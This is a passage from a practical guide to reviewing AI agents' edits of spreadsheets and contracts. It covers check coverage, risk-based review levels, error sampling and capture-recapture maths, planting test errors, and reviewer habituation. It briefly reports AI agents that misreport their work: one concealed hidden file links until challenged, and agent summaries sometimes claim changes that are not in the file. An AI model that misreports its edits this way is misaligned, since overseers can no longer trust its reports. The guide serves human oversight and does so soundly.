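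The book is also a good model for step 7. Its decisions log records each decision, the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. A short assurance statement then describes the checks and the known limitations. Croll's auditors identify the file by its name, date, time and size, but a hash does this more reliably.

### Which checks expose the seven edits

The table shows how steps 2 to 5 would handle the edits to the example workbook and contract. "Yes" means the check points to the faulty cell or clause. "Clue" means the check shows a relevant change, but a reader still has to recognise the fault. Tracing here covers only the forecast and the liability cap.

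| Edit | What the agent had to do | Scope check | Diff or redline | Tests | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast | Tidy the Summary sheet's layout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed row | Add the late item | No | Clue | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong rate | Rewrite the forecast formula | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowed definition | Clarify the definitions | No | Clue | Yes | Yes |
| Stale cross-reference | Add an insurance clause | No | No | Yes | No |
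| Softened duty | Tidy the wording | No | Clue | Yes | No |
| Untracked deletion | Tidy the wording with tracking on | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The scope check catches only two of the seven. With the missed row and the stale cross-reference, the agent failed to make a change that the document needed, so there is no out-of-scope edit to find. The scope should therefore also list the required changes. The other three misses are edits to parts that the agent was allowed to change, and a tighter scope would help with some of them. If the request had said to leave every "shall", "may" and "not" alone, the check would have caught the softened duty.

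The tests catch everything, but they would do less well in practice, where testers don't already know the faults and so can't choose tests to expose them. Nobody will change every input in a workbook with hundreds, so testers need the diff to see where to look. Tracing misses the last three edits because reporting duties and assignment rights weren't on the list of key terms. A team that cares about them should add them to the list.

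These four checks are unlikely to catch mistakes that were already in the baseline or requests that were themselves wrong. Step 6 is mainly meant to catch those.

### How much effort an edit deserves

Many edits are not worth the expense of running all seven steps. The cost of spreadsheet errors varies widely. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) examined 25 working spreadsheets. According to the summary in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009), nine had no errors, six had errors that did not affect the results, and ten had errors worth between about $217,000 and $110 million.

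*Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (Butler, 2008) describes how British tax inspectors decided in stages whether to continue a review. The auditor first considers the money at risk and any legal or reputational damage, without opening the file. The auditor then judges how likely errors are, based on how well the developer understood the problem and tested the result, and only then looks at the file's size and complexity. A template deserves more review effort than a spreadsheet used once, because reuse multiplies the harm from any error.

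Reversibility matters as well as cost. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives entering into a contract as an example of an action that may be hard to undo. It also describes how the automation company Dayos sorts its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60% alone, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For the next 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposal, and the agent isn't used for the remaining 10%.

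Documents need a third factor, which is how much depends on the edited part. A reviewer can count the formulas that use a cell, directly or through other formulas, or the clauses that use a defined term. These levels combine the three factors:

| Level | When it applies | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Errors are cheap and easy to undo, and almost nothing depends on the edited part | Steps 1 to 3, with a full review of a few edits chosen at random |
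| Standard | People rely on the result, or other figures or clauses depend on the edited part | All seven steps, with one reviewer |
| Heavy | Errors are expensive or hard to undo, or much of the document depends on the edited part | All seven steps, with two reviewers working separately |

The worst of the three factors should set the level of review. If a team averaged them, the narrowed definition might get a light review because it changes only a few words in a draft that anyone can restore. The level can also rise without further editing, because a contract draft is easy to correct only until someone sends it. The heavy review should happen before then.

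A rough calculation shows when a second reviewer is worthwhile. Suppose an edit has a 2% chance of containing a silent error that would cost 900,000, the most the narrowed definition could cost the customer. If a second reader raises the chance of catching it from 56% to 69%, the second reading saves 0.02 × 0.13 × 900,000, or 2,340 on average. That probably pays for a few hours' work. If the error would cost only 9,000, the average saving is about 23.

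### The accountants' checklist

In June 2026, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published *How to identify AI errors in financial models*, a 13-point checklist for AI-built models. It draws on advice from Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body. Reviewers should look for hidden sheets, rows and columns; links to other files; fixed numbers inside formulas; and formulas that change partway across a forecast. They should also check that the balance sheet balances without a "plug", a number chosen to make the two sides agree.

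The checklist is for new models, so it has no baseline, scope or diff. It also doesn't include changing an input to see what happens or tracing a figure to its source. Of the three faults in the example workbook, it would probably catch only the frozen forecast, since the article also warns about fixed numbers where a formula should be. It would catch the missed row only if the workbook already had an internal check on the total. It would miss the wrong rate, because there is no row of similar formulas to compare it with.

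Several questions are worth adding to step 6 because they can reveal faults that were already in the baseline. For example, the reviewer asks whether the forecast implies more sales than the company can produce, whether debt goes negative, and whether assets lose more value than they had. When an agent has built the whole workbook, these questions have to replace the diff, and the tests and tracing become more important.

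The article suggests asking the AI whether it added anything hidden, then checking the answer by hand. Schnoor recalls an AI that missed links to other files and admitted it only when he pointed them out.

### What a sample can find

Checking a random sample of cells works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. Suppose an agent has changed 2,000 formula cells, three of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is:

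1 − (1900 × 1899 × 1898) ÷ (2000 × 1999 × 1998) = 14%

The reviewer also has to notice any error in the sample. If three of 2,000 cells are wrong and the reviewer checks 100 at random, a reviewer who notices 60% of the errors they look at has about a 9% chance of finding any of the three. The sample would need about 1,260 cells to have a 95% chance of including one, and at that point the reviewer might as well check all 2,000. But if 100 of the cells were wrong, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include some.

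A sample with no errors is weak evidence that the other cells are correct. Even if the reviewer would notice every error, a sample of 100 correct cells is compatible with nearly 60 wrong ones among 2,000. Reading each distinct relative formula once is usually better, since 2,000 cells may contain only 40 of them.

Risk is a good guide to which edits need a full review, but a full review should include the low-risk cells too. Butler lists some types of cell that deserve extra checks, such as formulas containing constants or absolute references. Panko objects that there are probably tens of ordinary formulas for each obviously risky one, so most errors are in the ordinary ones. Suppose 100 complex formulas have a 5% error rate and 1,900 ordinary ones have a 1% rate. That gives 5 errors in the complex formulas and 19 in the ordinary ones, so a reviewer who checked only the complex formulas would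 miss at least 19 of the 24 errors.

Bradley and McDaid use a partial review to decide whether to stop, continue or rebuild the spreadsheet. They count a block of copied formulas once, because its errors aren't independent. In their worked cases, they start from a belief equivalent to having seen 5 errors in 100 formulas. After n more formulas with x errors, the estimated error rate is:

(5 + x) ÷ (100 + n)

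The estimate drops to 2.5% if the next 100 formulas contain no errors and rises to 7.5% if they contain 10. Bradley and McDaid tried the method on three finance spreadsheets from a college. In one, the probability that the error rate was below 5% stayed above 95% after the first 100 formulas, so the review could have stopped soon afterwards. In another, that probability was only 20% at the end.

The method assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the formulas checked, which people rarely do, and it does not cover omissions. A limit of 5% would also allow 100 wrong formulas out of 2,000. The method is more useful for deciding to rebuild a workbook than for approving one.

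### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two reviewers. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two-thirds. If 10 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 15:

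12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

This assumes that both people reviewed the whole of the same version, worked separately, and reported only real errors, and that every error was equally easy to find. When the counts are small, a correction by the statistician Chapman is safer. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 14.9 here. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48,000 software inspections and found Chapman's version the most suitable of six for two people. They used the estimate to decide whether a document needed another inspection, with a pass mark of 57% or 70% of the estimated errors. The two people in the example found 94%, so their document would pass at either mark.

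But *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, concludes that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the number of remaining faults. The earlier example of reviewers who find 90% of easy errors and 22% of hard ones shows how large the underestimate can be. If a workbook has 10 errors of each kind, each reviewer finds about 11 on average, and the two have about 9 in common. The estimated total is again about 15, which would leave one error unfound, but about six remain.

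The estimate of remaining errors is therefore best treated as a minimum. It may be low only because both reviewers missed the errors that are hard to find, but a high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking. Two AI checkers would probably give an even lower estimate, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Measuring a reviewer's own detection rate

Published detection rates come from other reviewers and files, but a team can measure its own rate by planting errors in an agent's edit before the review. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones, the detection rate is 60%. The edit therefore probably contained about 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewer missed about 6 of them.

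One review gives only a rough estimate. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%, which would mean between 11 and 25 real errors. If the team combines several reviews and finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%.

Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding* warns that the method works only if planted errors behave like real ones. The seven worked edits and any errors the team has found in its agents' work are a good starting point. Planting twenty typing mistakes would mostly measure how well someone proofreads. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) recommends planting errors across the whole product and at every level of severity. It also notes that people commonly forget to remove the planted errors or cause new ones while removing them.

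The safest solution is never to put planted errors in the real file:

1. Record the hash of the agent's version, lock that file and make a copy.
2. Have someone other than the reviewer plant the errors in the copy. Each should change one cell or phrase, and a separate list should give its location and original contents.
3. Let the reviewer work on the copy without knowing how many errors it contains.
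4. Use the list to separate planted errors from real ones, then correct the real ones in a fresh copy of the locked file.
5. Compare the corrected file with the locked one. Only the corrections should appear in the diff.
6. Delete the seeded copy, or move it where nobody can send it by mistake.

The last step is particularly important for contracts. If a draft with a planted "may assign" reached the other side, the team would have caused the kind of harm it was trying to prevent.

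### When to reject the whole edit

If a reviewer finds one fault and knows its cause, correcting it is usually enough. But when there are many faults, others probably remain, and correcting only the known ones leaves the rest in the file. The team should reject the whole edit and start again from the baseline if:

- the agent made changes outside the scope that nobody can explain
- a contract that should have full markup contains an untracked change of wording
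- several formulas have become fixed numbers
- the agent's summary claims a change that isn't in the file
- the diff is much longer than the request justifies, and nobody has time to read it
- a second round of corrections still turns up new faults.

An agent can very quickly make a mess that is too large to repair. In ICAEW's *AI in Excel* (2026), Schnoor describes one that filled a column with 1,000 different formulas in a second, all containing fixed numbers. He also warns that an agent may solve the same problem differently each time. A second attempt therefore needs its own review, even if parts of the first were approved. It is more likely to succeed if the request is narrower or split into stages.

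Asking the agent to redo an edit until a version passes the checks is risky. Suppose the checks pass every sound edit and miss one faulty edit in five. If 90% of the agent's attempts are sound, only about 2% of the versions that pass will be faulty, but if 10% are sound, about 64% of the versions that pass will be faulty. Repeated failures suggest that the agent is bad at the task, so a pass after several of them is much weaker evidence that the edit is sound. After two or three failures, a person should probably make the edit.

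### Signs that a review has become a formality

Reviewers may check less as they get used to an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of code from AI agents through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

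Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved. The same doubt applies to the rate at which people reject or change an agent's work, which IMDA recommends tracking. A low rate may mean that people approve without looking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

IMDA also treats short response times as a warning, but a long response time doesn't show that a review was careful. In the code study, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was waiting in a queue, while the number of comments fell. The time a reviewer spends with the file open would be more informative.

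Planted errors help show whether reviewers are finding fewer errors because the agent has improved or because they are missing more. If the agent has improved, reviewers should still catch as many planted errors as before. A fall from 60 of 100 planted errors caught to 40 of 100 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

Some signs can be spotted without statistics: the scope is dated later than the edit, every record contains the same sentence, or nobody can say which file the reviewer approved. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else examine long runs of approvals. They didn't test either measure, and a new reviewer may know less about the workbook or contract, so a team that rotates reviewers should measure detection rates before and after.
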